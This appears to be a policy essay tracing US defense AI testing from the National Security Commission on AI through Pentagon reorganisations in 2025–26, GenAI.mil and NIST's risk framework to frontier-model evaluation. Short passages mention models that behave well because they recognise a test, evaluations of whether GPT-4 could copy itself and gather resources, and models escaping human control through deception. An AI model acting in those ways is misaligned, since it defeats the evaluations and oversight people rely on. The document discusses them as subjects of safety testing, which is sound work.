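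The Pentagon replied that the cuts returned the office to the role Congress had written for it and placed more trust in the services. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary under Biden, partly agreed. He valued the office and its contractors but told the magazine that its scope had grown over the years, that its oversight was burdensome, and that "scaling it back might make some sense". The office reported in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it had continued to provide independent evaluations. But it also planned to study what expertise the wider test workforce had lost, and it missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganization had affected its work.

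Kendall's point is a fair argument for a smaller office, but a weaker one for removing most contractors within a week and studying the lost expertise afterwards.

### Speed as the first priority

The department also moved the CDAO under the research and engineering chief in August 2025, after three years in which the office had reported directly to the deputy secretary. Hegseth then gave the office new priorities in an AI strategy issued on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The Defense Department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

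The strategy requires the CDAO to arrange with vendors for military users to get the latest models within 30 days of public release. Officials must treat the ability to meet this deadline as a primary criterion when they buy models. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas in which officials should eliminate "blockers", and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which here means AI that does not fully do what its users intend.

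Parts of the strategy resemble what the Commission wanted. Hegseth asked for modular designs with documented interfaces, which would also make it easier to attach test tools. One of his seven lead projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation. He also wanted operators to try new AI in the field and report back within days, and the Commission had likewise called for testing to continue after fielding.

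The CDAO must track how fast projects deploy, how much people use each system and how it affects missions. Hegseth said that the speed metrics would be "the new benchmarks for programs across the department", as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The CDAO could choose to include errors in its measures of mission impact. The strategy does not require independent test results before deployment.

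The waiver board cannot waive the operational tests that the law requires for major weapons programs, but that protection covers little AI. The National Academies committee found in 2023 that the Air Force had not yet bought any modern AI through its standard process for major programs. AI arrived as research projects, demonstrations and upgrades to existing systems. The rules for testing those come mostly from department policy, which the board can waive.

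### How commercial models reach military users

The clearest case of the new approach is GenAI.mil, a department-wide portal to commercial language models. It opened in late 2025 and already had a version of Google's Gemini when officials added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026, Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. By then, more than 1.7 million of the department's roughly three million people had used the portal, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. The department expects them to use the new tools for planning, policy, logistics and market research.

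The only check that ExecutiveGov reports for both products is Impact Level 5 accreditation, which shows that a service adequately protects sensitive but unclassified information. It does not measure whether the model's answers are right. A chatbot could keep a supply report secure and still misstate how much fuel a unit has. The department may have run other tests that it has not announced, and its December 2024 toolkit gives project teams a method for running them.

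The January strategy gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", aimed at what Hegseth called ideological tuning. It also gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Defense One (2026) interpreted this to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard that applies to any use of force.

The clause also affects who does the testing, because a vendor that forbids the use of its model for choosing targets has little reason to test it for that purpose. Once the contract removes the restriction, the department has to do that testing itself or find someone else to do it. In the dispute over these terms, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow its Claude models in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored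 to 'warfighter needs'*. The article added that the designation had since been overturned.

In 2020 the Commission proposed commercial testbeds in which independent research centers would compare rival products on the same military tasks. GenAI.mil offers rival models side by side, which gives the department some of the same choice. But if officials compare the models mainly by how many people use them, they may choose the most convenient one. Readers may like a fluent summary that contains a wrong figure, and such errors are harder to detect than those of image software that counts craters, which can be tested on a set of marked photographs.

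The department's earlier test projects came closer to the 2020 design but used different testers. Scale AI sells AI products and services to the military, so it lacks the freedom from commercial interests that the Commission valued in research centers. Scale may well have had more experience with language models than those centers did in 2024, but it still had a conflict of interest. The department could have reduced that conflict by having a center such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory hold the test questions and do the scoring.

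### The assessment framework that Congress ordered

The defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, addressed the lack of a common standard. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a cross-department team led by the head of the CDAO. The team must write a standard framework for assessing AI models that covers performance standards, test procedures, documentation, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The depth of each assessment must match the risk of the intended use, which is close to the Commission's idea that confidence should depend on what is at stake.

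The section orders much of what the July 2020 memo recommended, but does not mention the Commission. The memo had allowed the department six months to complete a framework. Congress required the department to create the team by June 1, 2026, and finish the framework by June 1, 2027, almost seven years after the memo. The department then has until January 1, 2028, to assess all its "major" AI systems. The 30-day deployment target took effect in January 2026, so new models may reach users for nearly 17 months before the department must have a common way of assessing them.

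The definition of a major system also leaves gaps. To qualify, a system must have at least 500 users a year, support military operations or department functions, and affect an information system whose failure or compromise would have serious consequences. GenAI.mil would easily meet the first condition. The truck finder, with perhaps 60 analysts, would fall outside the definition even if commanders chose targets from its reports. The department can assess smaller systems, but the law does not require it.

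The operational test office is also missing from the list of required members, which includes the research and engineering chief, the services' purchasing executives, and the AI and information officers. The Secretary may add others, but without the test office, most of the people writing the framework would come from organizations that buy or deploy AI. The framework must include a way to use assessments from other federal agencies, which could bring in outside test results, including those from CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models.

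The act also created a task force on isolated computing environments where staff can experiment with AI, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Such environments would partly meet the Commission's request for shared testbeds. Lawfare reported that the act increased Congress's oversight of autonomous weapons and directed the intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* notes a ban on AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with possible waivers for research and evaluation. The ban is based on the models' origin, regardless of their test results.

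Together, the House and Senate defense bills for fiscal 2027 include measures that would support AI testing and others that would promote deployment. The House version would create a program for reporting and analyzing AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, and a framework for rapidly deploying AI models, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. Incident reports would give testers a record of real failures to build new tests from, which the department needs however quickly it deploys AI. The Senate committee's bill would set up a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

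The House passed its FY 2027 defense policy bill by 219 votes to 206 on July 22, 2026, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate on its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-November, after the midterm elections, the two chambers still had to agree on a final act, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain.

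### Does speed have to cost evidence?

Supporters of speed have a reasonable case. GAO found that the department expected its major programs to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, and programs often blamed delays on problems that appeared in testing. Slow tests are less useful for AI because the vendor may replace the model before the report is ready. Users in the field also find faults that testers never thought of. And if a rival adopts useful AI first, the delay puts troops at greater risk. In a November 2025 speech quoted by Defense News, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

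GAO added a qualification that weakens the case against testers. It described late test failures as a symptom of programs that had begun with unrealistic promises. Cutting the test would not make the promises more realistic, and troops would discover the fault instead.

How much field use can replace testing depends on whether people notice the errors and can tolerate them. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff use a chatbot to summarize 100,000 supply reports a month, and 1% of the summaries contain a wrong quantity. If readers catch four out of five of those, 200 errors a month get through, and usage statistics count them as normal use. This may be acceptable for routine paperwork, especially if the old method was no better. But when software recommends targets, one error can kill people, and an enemy can cause the system to fail at the worst moment. Field experience also can't protect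 the first unit attacked this way.

The department can do substantial testing within the 30-day limit if the tests are ready in advance. Suppose three vendors each release six models a year and the department uses them for 20 kinds of task. If one team needs a week to test one model on one task from scratch, the 360 tests take 360 team-weeks, or about eight teams working 48 weeks a year. Suppose instead that the department has a common set of tests that takes a week to run on each model, plus a prepared test for each task that takes a day to run. The total falls to 90 team-weeks, or about two teams. Working together, they could finish testing each release in two and a half weeks.

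Project Maven's evaluation system made a similar saving. The hard part comes before the release, when people have to write the tests, hide them from vendors and replace them once vendors learn what is in them. That work requires permanent staff and funding that does not depend on a single program.

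## Did the Commission foresee the testing of frontier models?

The Commission foresaw several of the harms that testers of frontier models now look for, including machine-written propaganda, automated cyber attacks and engineered pathogens. It proposed to counter them with better defenses, closer coordination between agencies and stronger biosecurity policy. It designed its testing plan to address a different concern, that a system the government had acquired for a particular job would do it badly.

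### What the Commission wrote about language models

The commissioners knew of GPT-3, which was less than a year old when they finished their work. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, an introductory part of their final report, cites OpenAI's paper on the model. The Commission wrote there that few people five years earlier would have predicted systems whose text was "almost indistinguishable from human prose".

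In a January 2021 draft of its final report, NSCAI cited the paper again in a table of current uses of AI. The table lists answering questions, writing from a few contextual clues, and producing computer code from a spoken or written description. One of the table's sources is a news story about a developer who used OpenAI's technology to build websites by describing them. Elsewhere in the draft, the commissioners expected researchers to produce systems that could summarize complicated material and hold a conversation, abilities they thought the next generation of human-machine teams would need.

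The Commission knew that language models existed and could already write code. It discussed them as a better way for people to work with computers, and a footnote to the final text still described machine learning systems as "trained to solve narrow tasks". That was a fair description of most systems in use at the time. But the GPT-3 paper's main finding was that one model could attempt many tasks, even if it did many of them poorly. The commissioners cited the paper for the quality of GPT-3's prose and drew no conclusions from the range of tasks it could attempt.

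The Commission treated general AI as a research goal. In the January draft, it judged that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but it wanted the United States to keep studying the subject because success would have enormous effects on the economy, society and security. It did not connect the possibility of general AI with testing.

#### How the narrow-AI assumption shaped the tests

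Much of the testing plan depends on the commissioners' expectation, stated in the footnote in the July 2020 memo, that the Defense Department would begin with narrow AI for defined uses. When the use is defined, testers know what to put in the requirement, which examples to collect, which conditions count as realistic and which human performance to compare with the machine's. Testers of the truck finder know all of these because the system has one use, finding trucks. The Commission's proposal to label each system with the narrow task its developers had tested it for also makes sense when uses are defined.

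A general-purpose model does not come with a fixed list of uses. An office may buy one to summarize reports, but the same model can also translate, write code and draft persuasive letters. A "tested for summaries" label would be accurate but would cover only a small part of what the model can do, and nothing in the product would stop users from applying it to other tasks.

In 2024, Wichita State University and its partners told NIST in a public comment that foundation models, which are general models that developers adapt to many purposes, need "fundamentally different approaches" to testing. Three years earlier, the Commission had made nearly the same claim about AI as a whole when it compared AI with older military equipment. The commissioners were distinguishing AI, such as an image classifier, from equipment such as a tank. Wichita State and its partners drew a further distinction between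 that kind of AI and models like GPT-3.

The word "emergent" has shifted in a similar way. Horvitz and colleagues used it for effects that arise when an agency connects several systems. AI researchers later used it for abilities that appear in a single model as developers train larger versions. To find these abilities, testers have to try the model on tasks outside its intended use.

### The threats in Chapter 1

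The Commission came closest to the concerns of today's evaluators in Chapter 1, on emerging threats. The January draft lists five: propaganda and disinformation, the harvesting of personal data to target individuals, faster cyber attacks, attacks on AI systems themselves, and biotechnology.

NSCAI's description of AI propaganda fits the language models that followed. It expected AI to produce original text as well as fake images, audio and video. It contrasted the old practice of sending one powerful message to a million people with sending "a million individualized messages", each fitted to the recipient's digital life and emotional state. The commissioners wrote that machine learning tools could already find weaknesses in software and hide malicious code, and that AI could contribute to every phase of a cyber attack. They also feared that AI might help someone engineer a pathogen to be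 more lethal, or to target people with a particular genetic profile.

The remedies show how they understood these dangers:

| Threat in the January 2021 draft | Main remedy the Commission proposed | What anyone would test |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda and disinformation | A 24-hour interagency center; a prize fund for tools that detect fakes | Detection tools |
| Harvesting of personal data | Data protection policy; screening of foreign investment | The government's own AI, for leaks of private data |
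| Faster cyber attacks | AI-enabled defenses on government networks | The defenses, at large scale and under attack |
| Attacks on AI systems | A national framework for protecting AI; dedicated red teams | Government AI systems, for weaknesses |
| Engineered pathogens | A broader National Biodefense Strategy | Nothing |

In every row the danger comes from an adversary that has its own AI, and the government protects itself. The biology passage names the Chinese genetics company BGI and Russia's record with nerve agents. The commissioners did not discuss whether an attacker might use a model built by an American company, which is the case that most dangerous-capability evaluations examine. Testing an American model is useful against that threat because its developer can change, restrict or withhold it, which the US government cannot do to a model in a rival's laboratory.

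### Two kinds of test compared

The Commission's testing differs from frontier model testing in more than the choice of question. The second column of the table below describes the approach researchers had worked out by 2023, though practice varies between developers.

| | The Commission's plan | Frontier model testing |
|---|---|---|
| What testers examine | A system with a defined use, together with its users and connected systems | A general-purpose model, often before anyone has settled its uses |
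| The question | Does it perform as intended in realistic conditions? | What serious harm could it enable or cause? |
| Who tests | The project team, military testers and research centers working for the buyer | The developer, outside specialists and government institutes that may never buy the model |
| When | From design through years of use | During training, before release and after major changes |
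| After a bad result | Repair the system, limit its use or buy another | Add safeguards, restrict access, tighten security or delay release |

Work on how AI systems perform under attack continued alongside work on misuse. On the same day in July 2024, NIST released free software that measures how attacks degrade an AI system's performance, which was a concern of the Commission, and a draft guide to managing the misuse of powerful general models, which starts from the harm that misuse could cause.

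#### A report summarizer, bought in 2021

Suppose an Army supply command buys a language model in 2021 to summarize maintenance reports and follows the Commission's advice exactly.

The command sets a checkable requirement that fewer than 2% of summaries contain a wrong quantity. Testers collect 500 reports that the vendor has never seen and find four bad summaries, which is just few enough to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is under the limit. They also try reports full of typing errors and reports from another service. They measure whether officers who read the summaries make better decisions than officers who read the originals. A red team hides a misleading sentence in a report to see whether the model repeats it. After delivery, the command logs the model's outputs and checks a sample every month.

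This test would have been thorough, and better than most software received. But the testers would not have asked the model to write a convincing message impersonating a commanding officer, or to look for weaknesses in a piece of software, because those tasks are not part of the summarizer's job. If someone had raised them, the command could reasonably have answered that its users held security clearances and that the model ran on a protected network.

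That answer is right about the command's own copy. But the vendor may sell the same model to thousands of other customers, some of whom hide who they are, and the harm they could do doesn't depend on whether the Army bought it. A purchase is therefore a poor time to find out how a general model could help an attacker. The buyer has no duty to investigate this and can protect only itself.

A test for misuse in 2021 would probably have found little risk from cyber attacks or biology, since models of that period were weak at both. Its main value would have been as a baseline for measuring each later model.

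#### Why a good score means less

An accuracy test estimates how a system usually behaves, while a misuse test is meant to find the most that a determined person could get out of it, so the same score means something different in each.

Suppose a model gives a harmful, working answer to a certain request in only 1% of attempts. A summarizer with a 1% error rate would pass the command's requirement, but an attacker can ask repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at 299 tries. The truck finder's testers used the same calculation to work out how many flawless trials they needed. Applying it to an attacker assumes that the attacker can recognize a working answer, which is easy for a program that either runs or crashes and much harder for a biological recipe.

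Testers of harmful abilities also have trouble interpreting negative results. When the truck finder misses a truck, the miss is recorded, but when a model fails to help with an attack, it may lack the ability or the testers may have asked badly. Someone may later find a better way of asking, or connect the model to tools that the testers didn't have. The Commission's practice of testing repeatedly through a system's life would help, although the Commission designed it for changes in the model and the battlefield, and here the attacker's skill changes as well.

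#### Access, timing and consequences

The testers the Commission envisioned would have worked for the customer, and a contract could have given them the vendor's data and test records. Testers of frontier models often work for organizations that don't plan to buy the models. They depend on the developer's cooperation or on a law that compels it, so the Commission's advice on contracts is of little help to them.

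Release matters more for a general model than for a weapon. A military service can recall a faulty targeting system, and a company that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw it. But if the company publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy permanently. The Commission rightly wanted military systems tested during field use, but such testing comes too late for a model released this way.

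A bad test result also calls for a different response in each case. If the truck finder fails in winter, the department can retrain it, keep it for summer use or buy product B. A model that could give serious help to an attacker is dangerous even before it is on sale, because someone might steal it. The developer may have to improve its security before continuing training. The Commission also worried about theft, but as a loss of American advantage.

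### Two papers that put the other question

In August 2021, five months after the final report, Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher on AI policy, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They argued that the usual tools of government could not keep pace with AI, so governments should invest in measuring and monitoring what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

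Whittlestone and Clark's main addition was to separate measurement from government purchasing. The Commission wanted the government to test systems it planned to use and learn which commercial products suited military tasks, while Whittlestone and Clark wanted it to monitor the whole field, including systems that only private companies used, to spot harmful products and strategically important new abilities early. A government that followed this advice might have run the same tasks on every leading language model each year, and a jump in the ability to write working attack code would have shown up in the results. The Commission had asked NIST to keep refreshing its metrics, which would have provided some of the tools, but it had not asked anyone to regularly measure systems across the industry and report the results to policymakers.

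Whittlestone and Clark said much less about what should happen to a particular model after an alarming measurement. Toby Shevlane, Sebastian Farquhar, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues addressed that question in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). Whittlestone and Clark were co-authors, along with researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. The paper defined extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption of the social and political order.

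"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) paired dangerous-capability evaluations, which cover abilities such as attacking computer systems, manipulating people or helping someone acquire weapons, with alignment evaluations. These check whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully and whether it behaves as its developers intend across a very wide range of situations. The second check extends the Commission's "perform as intended" standard, which applied to a system doing one job.

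Shevlane and colleagues also proposed that developers test smaller models before starting a large training run, test the new model at intervals during training, and test it again before and after release. The results would help developers decide whether to continue training, whom to give access to, how well to guard the model and what to tell governments and the public. Developers would treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or it pursued harmful ends itself. Under this rule, a developer could not dismiss a bad result because the product was meant for a harmless use such as summarizing reports.

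Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged the approach's limits. Evaluators can miss a danger that nobody has thought of, and some harms depend on how people and institutions react to a model, which a laboratory test won't reproduce. A sufficiently capable model might also behave well because it recognizes a test. The Commission had warned that no test set covers every real condition, but it had not considered a system that changes its behavior during a test.

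### The best case that the Commission did foresee it

A defender of the Commission can put together a stronger case than the narrow-AI footnote suggests.

In the January draft, NSCAI called for dedicated red teams that would "assume an offensive posture", much as people do when they test chatbots for harmful answers. Besides proposing the shared red-team community, the commissioners quoted with approval a 2020 proposal by the former Pentagon official Michèle Flournoy and colleagues for an independent national red team. It would bring together AI researchers, military operators, testers and intelligence agencies to imitate a realistic enemy.

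The Commission's report describes most of the parts of a body that tests frontier models. Chapter 1 sets out the threats, and the report describes a method of testing, recognizes the shortage of experts and gives NIST, a civilian agency, the job of supplying metrics for AI models. The Commission also went further than many of its contemporaries in treating an AI model as something that a skilled opponent would study and exploit.

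The argument fails because the red teams were meant to protect the government's own AI systems from deception and sabotage. NSCAI placed them under the heading of threats to AI systems. Flournoy's national team would likewise have tested American AI against enemy attacks. A red team following these instructions would test the summarizer by planting a false sentence in a maintenance report. It would not test how far the model would help a criminal with a subscription, because in that case the model works perfectly and the victim is somebody else.

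The draft's vocabulary has the same bias. In the draft, NSCAI used "AI assurance" to mean the science of defending AI against attack, which is narrower than the meaning in Chapter 7, the grounds for justified confidence. Neither meaning covers protecting outsiders from an AI system that works properly.

Still, the Commission could have extended the red teams' orders to cover misuse with perhaps one more sentence, and the same people could have done both jobs. It foresaw both the harms and the testing method, but in its published argument it never proposed testing models for those harms.

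### Why the two never met

#### The defense mandate

 

NSCAI described its mandate as advancing AI to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States". That made the Defense Department its main audience, and a department that buys equipment naturally asks whether the equipment works. This is a good explanation for why the testing chapter took the buyer's point of view.

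The Commission's mandate does not fully explain why it gave no one the task of testing American models for dangerous capabilities. The commissioners read that mandate broadly enough to cover immigration, patents, microchip factories and the civil rights of air travelers. An American model that could help a terrorist build a pathogen is a national security problem, and the Commission had already discussed engineered pathogens in its first chapter.

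#### The state of the technology

In 2021 most experts would have agreed that AI was narrow. AI100's *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a long-running Stanford study of AI, described all of that year's state-of-the-art applications as narrow AI. A commission that expected general systems to be decades away had little reason to build institutions for testing them, and the committees it needed to persuade might have found advice to build them far-fetched.

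The idea of checking a language model for misuse was already public. In February 2019, a month before the Commission started work, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, because it feared malicious use. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The GPT-3 paper, which the Commission cited, has a section on misuse, including disinformation, spam and phishing.

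Such a test was also practical. In May 2021, two months after the final report, Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn and colleagues at CSET published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, which tested GPT-3 on a series of disinformation tasks. In one experiment, the share of survey respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by people. The state of the technology explains the Commission's lack of urgency about models that could help with weapons, but it is a weak excuse for the same attitude to propaganda, a danger the commissioners described as already arriving.

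#### Members from large AI companies

Critics had two related complaints about the Commission, one of them about its chairman's investments. CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and funds connected with him had made dozens of investments in AI companies while he was chairman, without public disclosure. Walter Shaub, a former head of the federal ethics office, told CNBC that this was a conflict of interest. Schmidt's spokesperson replied that he had followed all the rules.

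The other complaint was that the Commission portrayed AI development as a race. In its January draft, NSCAI wrote that the winners of the AI competition would be "positioned to win a much larger game", and ended the introductory overview with "America must lead the charge." Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who co-founded the AI Now Institute, argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that talk of a race with China helps the largest technology companies present their own power as a national interest. On this view, a panel with senior people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle was always likely to recommend more spending on AI and few limits on its developers.

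According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, Moore of Google and Horvitz of Microsoft abstained from Chapters 2 and 11 over perceived conflicts of interest. Their abstentions might matter because the January draft of Chapter 2 proposes computing services from a pool of approved cloud providers, a business in which both companies compete. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work presented the business members' experience as a strength and wrote that these members were the most frustrated by the government's slow progress. On the race with China, the January draft warns that cutting technology ties would harm American research and companies.

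Abstaining from two chapters addresses conflicts over contracts, but testing raises a different possible conflict. Horvitz led the work behind Chapter 7 while he was a senior executive at Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and obtained an exclusive license to GPT-3 in September 2020. A rule requiring outsiders to test language models for misuse would have placed a burden on his employer. There is no evidence that this influenced the text, and the practices he proposed would have made it harder for any company to sell AI to the government.

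The later papers also suggest that company ties were not decisive, since people from industry proposed such tests themselves. Clark had co-founded an AI company when he and Whittlestone asked governments to monitor the industry, and many of Shevlane's co-authors worked for the developers whose models they wanted tested.

The Commission's framing of AI as a race probably had more effect than its membership. The July 2020 memo presented a testing framework as a way past a barrier to fielding AI quickly, so a good test was one that gave commanders the confidence to deploy. Dangerous-capability evaluations mostly produce reasons to wait, restrict access or spend more on security. Someone who believes the first country to field AI will have the advantage has little incentive to look for such reasons.

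## How did its ideas reach NIST and the AI Safety Institute?

The Commission closed in October 2021, two years before the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute at NIST. Its ideas could have reached the institute through law, official documents, former commissioners and staff, or the vocabulary that testers use. Similar ideas alone are weak evidence of influence, because many people called for better AI testing in those years. Better evidence would be a later text that names the Commission, or one whose similarity to the Commission's work has no equally good alternative explanation.

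By that test, the documents are the clearest evidence, but they show influence only on NIST's 2023 risk framework. The evidence from law is mixed, the evidence from people is real but mostly indirect, and the evidence from vocabulary is the weakest.

### What Congress told NIST to do

Congress gave NIST its main instructions on AI in section 5301 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021. The Commission published its final report two months later, so only its 2019 interim report and 2020 memos could have shaped the act.

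*Standards for artificial intelligence* (2021), a section of the US Code, requires NIST to support technical standards for trustworthy AI and guidelines for detecting bias in training data and applications. It also allows NIST to support research on verification, validation, resistance to attack, auditing methods and benchmarks. Most importantly, it gave NIST two years to work with companies and other agencies on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

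Congress authorized about $391 million for this work over five years, starting at $64 million for fiscal 2021 and rising to $93.7 million for fiscal 2025. These amounts are ceilings, and NIST receives the money only if Congress appropriates it separately.

Representative Elise Stefanik, who had championed the Commission's creation, said in March 2021 that she and her colleagues had put many of its recommendations into this act. MeriTalk's *Reps. Langevin, Stefanik Incorporating AI Recommendations, Growing Workforce in FY 2022 NDAA* included the National AI Initiative Act, the part of the act that contains section 5301, among those recommendations.

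The dates do not support this for the risk framework. Representative Eddie Bernice Johnson and five colleagues introduced the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* in the House on March 12, 2020. The bill's text that month already contained the voluntary framework, the two-year deadline and the same yearly sums. The Commission's first memo is dated March 2020, but a footnote cites a web page from March 29, so the memo came out at least 17 days after the bill.

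The Commission's interim report of November 2019 came before the House bill and complained that technical standards were lagging behind the technology. That may have encouraged the bill's sponsors, but the complaint was too general to be the source of a detailed clause. Senators had also already introduced an AI initiative bill in May 2019. Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021) says Congress built NIST's provisions on that bill, the House bill and a third from 2020.

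Congress changed the House text before passing it, and some of the changes resemble what the Commission had recommended. The table compares the provisions most relevant to testing.

| Provision | House bill, March 2020 | Act, January 2021 | Nearest request from the Commission in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary risk framework | Yes | Yes | None as specific |
| Money for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2021 | $64 million | $64 million | $50 million in extra funding (March) |
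| Benchmarks and auditing methods | Yes | Yes | Nationwide testing standards (March) |
| Testbeds for use before deployment | Yes, through research institutes | Yes, through research institutes | National testbeds for particular fields (October) |
| Documentation of models, including test results | No | Yes | Documentation of data, models and systems (March) |
| Documentation of connections between systems | No | Yes | Tests of systems joined together (July) |

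The last two rows are the best evidence that the Commission influenced the law. The House bill did not list documentation of models or systems among the subjects of NIST's research. The act lists both and calls for records of the "complications that may arise" when systems depend on each other. In March, NSCAI had recommended documentation that would let auditors trace data, models and systems. The danger of unexpected effects in connected systems is a theme of NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the July version of the document that Horvitz and colleagues later published.

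Congressional staff could instead have taken the idea of standard documentation for models and data sets directly from AI researchers, who had proposed it before 2020. The additions show that the Commission might have influenced the wording, but the dates rule out such influence on most of the other provisions.

The Commission may have helped more with the politics. When it asked for an extra $50 million for NIST, the White House was proposing to cut NIST's overall budget by 19%. The Commission, a bipartisan panel that Congress had created, gave supporters of the House bill a national security argument for a civilian standards agency. That could help explain how a science bill became part of a defense act, but the text doesn't show how much it mattered.

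### How NIST turned the instruction into a framework

NIST was already working on AI standards. President Trump ordered a federal plan for them in February 2019, and NIST published it as *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) that August, three months before the Commission's interim report. The plan covered metrics, benchmarks, testbeds and auditing tools, and the Commission later asked NIST to provide all of them.

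In July 2021, NIST invited comments on the new risk framework in the Federal Register (2021). It wrote that its work was "consistent with recommendations by" the Commission and with its own 2019 plan, and cited the Commission's final report in a footnote. In the next paragraph, it wrote that Congress had "directed" it to develop the framework. The wording suggests that NIST took its instructions from Congress and welcomed the Commission's support. Federal News Network described a stronger connection, reporting that NIST was "following the recommendations" of the Commission.

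NIST named the Commission again when it published the finished framework in January 2023. The summary of *AI RMF 1.0* lists the 2020 initiative act, the Commission's recommendations and the 2019 standards plan as the sources of the broader AI effort to which the framework belongs. This is the clearest documentary link between the Commission and the civilian testing that followed.

#### The testing part

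The framework divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Govern, an organization sets its policies and responsibilities. Under Map, it works out where a system will be used and whom it could harm. Under Measure, it tests the system, and under Manage, it responds to the results.

Under the Measure function of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, organizations choose suitable methods and metrics, evaluate the system, track risks over time, and check whether their measurements are effective. The evaluation covers accuracy and reliability, safety, security, privacy, fairness, and how well people can understand the system's outputs. NIST treats being "valid and reliable" as the basis for the other qualities, since a system that does not do its job cannot be trustworthy in other respects.

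For the truck finder, a team following Measure would record its test photographs, metrics and software tools. It would test the software in conditions like those the analysts work in, and note how far the results hold in other places and seasons. People who did not build the software would take part in the assessment. The team would check whether the software fails safely on images unlike any it was trained on, and would list the risks it could not measure. After the analysts began using the software, the team would keep monitoring it and ask them about errors.

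All of this also appears in *Key Considerations*, including the emphasis on testing throughout a system's life. But most of it was already good practice among engineers, so NIST could have arrived at it without the Commission.

The framework does not specify what miss rate is acceptable for the truck finder, or how many photographs a test needs. NIST leaves each organization to decide how much risk is tolerable, as the Commission had done when it declined to say how much confidence is enough. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023), a guide to the function by two lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, focuses on finding actionable instructions in a voluntary document. The center had sued the Commission over its closed meetings. NIST also publishes a playbook of suggestions for each step. Under Measure, it includes questions such as what testing,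 "if any", an organization has done to find errors and limitations.

The Commission had asked NIST for a regularly updated set of standards, metrics and tools. The framework meets part of that request by giving organizations a common structure for planning tests, but two teams could both follow it and still produce results that aren't comparable.

Use by other agencies also developed slowly. In its March 2022 progress report, *A Report to Congress*, NIST described a survey in which federal agencies reported minimal direct participation in AI standards work, in some cases because they lacked the resources. Several wanted common contract language for buying AI, which the Commission's plan also depended on.

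The Commission's testing chapter was about systems performing as intended. NIST's 2021 notice went further by saying that the framework should consider harmful outcomes from intended uses, secondary uses "and misuses of the AI". Including misuse meant that later officials could extend the framework to chatbots that might help an attacker.

### What the 2023 order and the institute's founders cited

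President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, has much in common with the Commission's agenda, including testbeds, standard evaluations, monitoring after deployment and a leading role for NIST, but it does not mention the Commission.

Biden's order cited the risk framework and directed NIST to write a companion to it for generative AI. This connects the Commission to the order indirectly, since NIST had named the Commission in the framework. The connection is weak, because Congress, the 2019 plan and 18 months of public comments also shaped the framework, and Biden's officials could have adopted it without knowing that the Commission had existed.

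The parts of the order about the most powerful models came from elsewhere. Biden required companies to tell the government about their "dual-use foundation models" and share the results of their red-team tests. The order defined these models partly by what they might do, such as help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate powerful cyber attacks, or escape human control through deception. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

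Those categories are close to the dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed five months earlier, and AI companies were already testing for some of them. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that more than 50 outside experts had tested the model. One group, the Alignment Research Center, checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that people inside and outside each company would test its models for risks such as biological and cyber misuse. Biden referred to these voluntary commitments in the order and asked US diplomats to encourage similar ones abroad.

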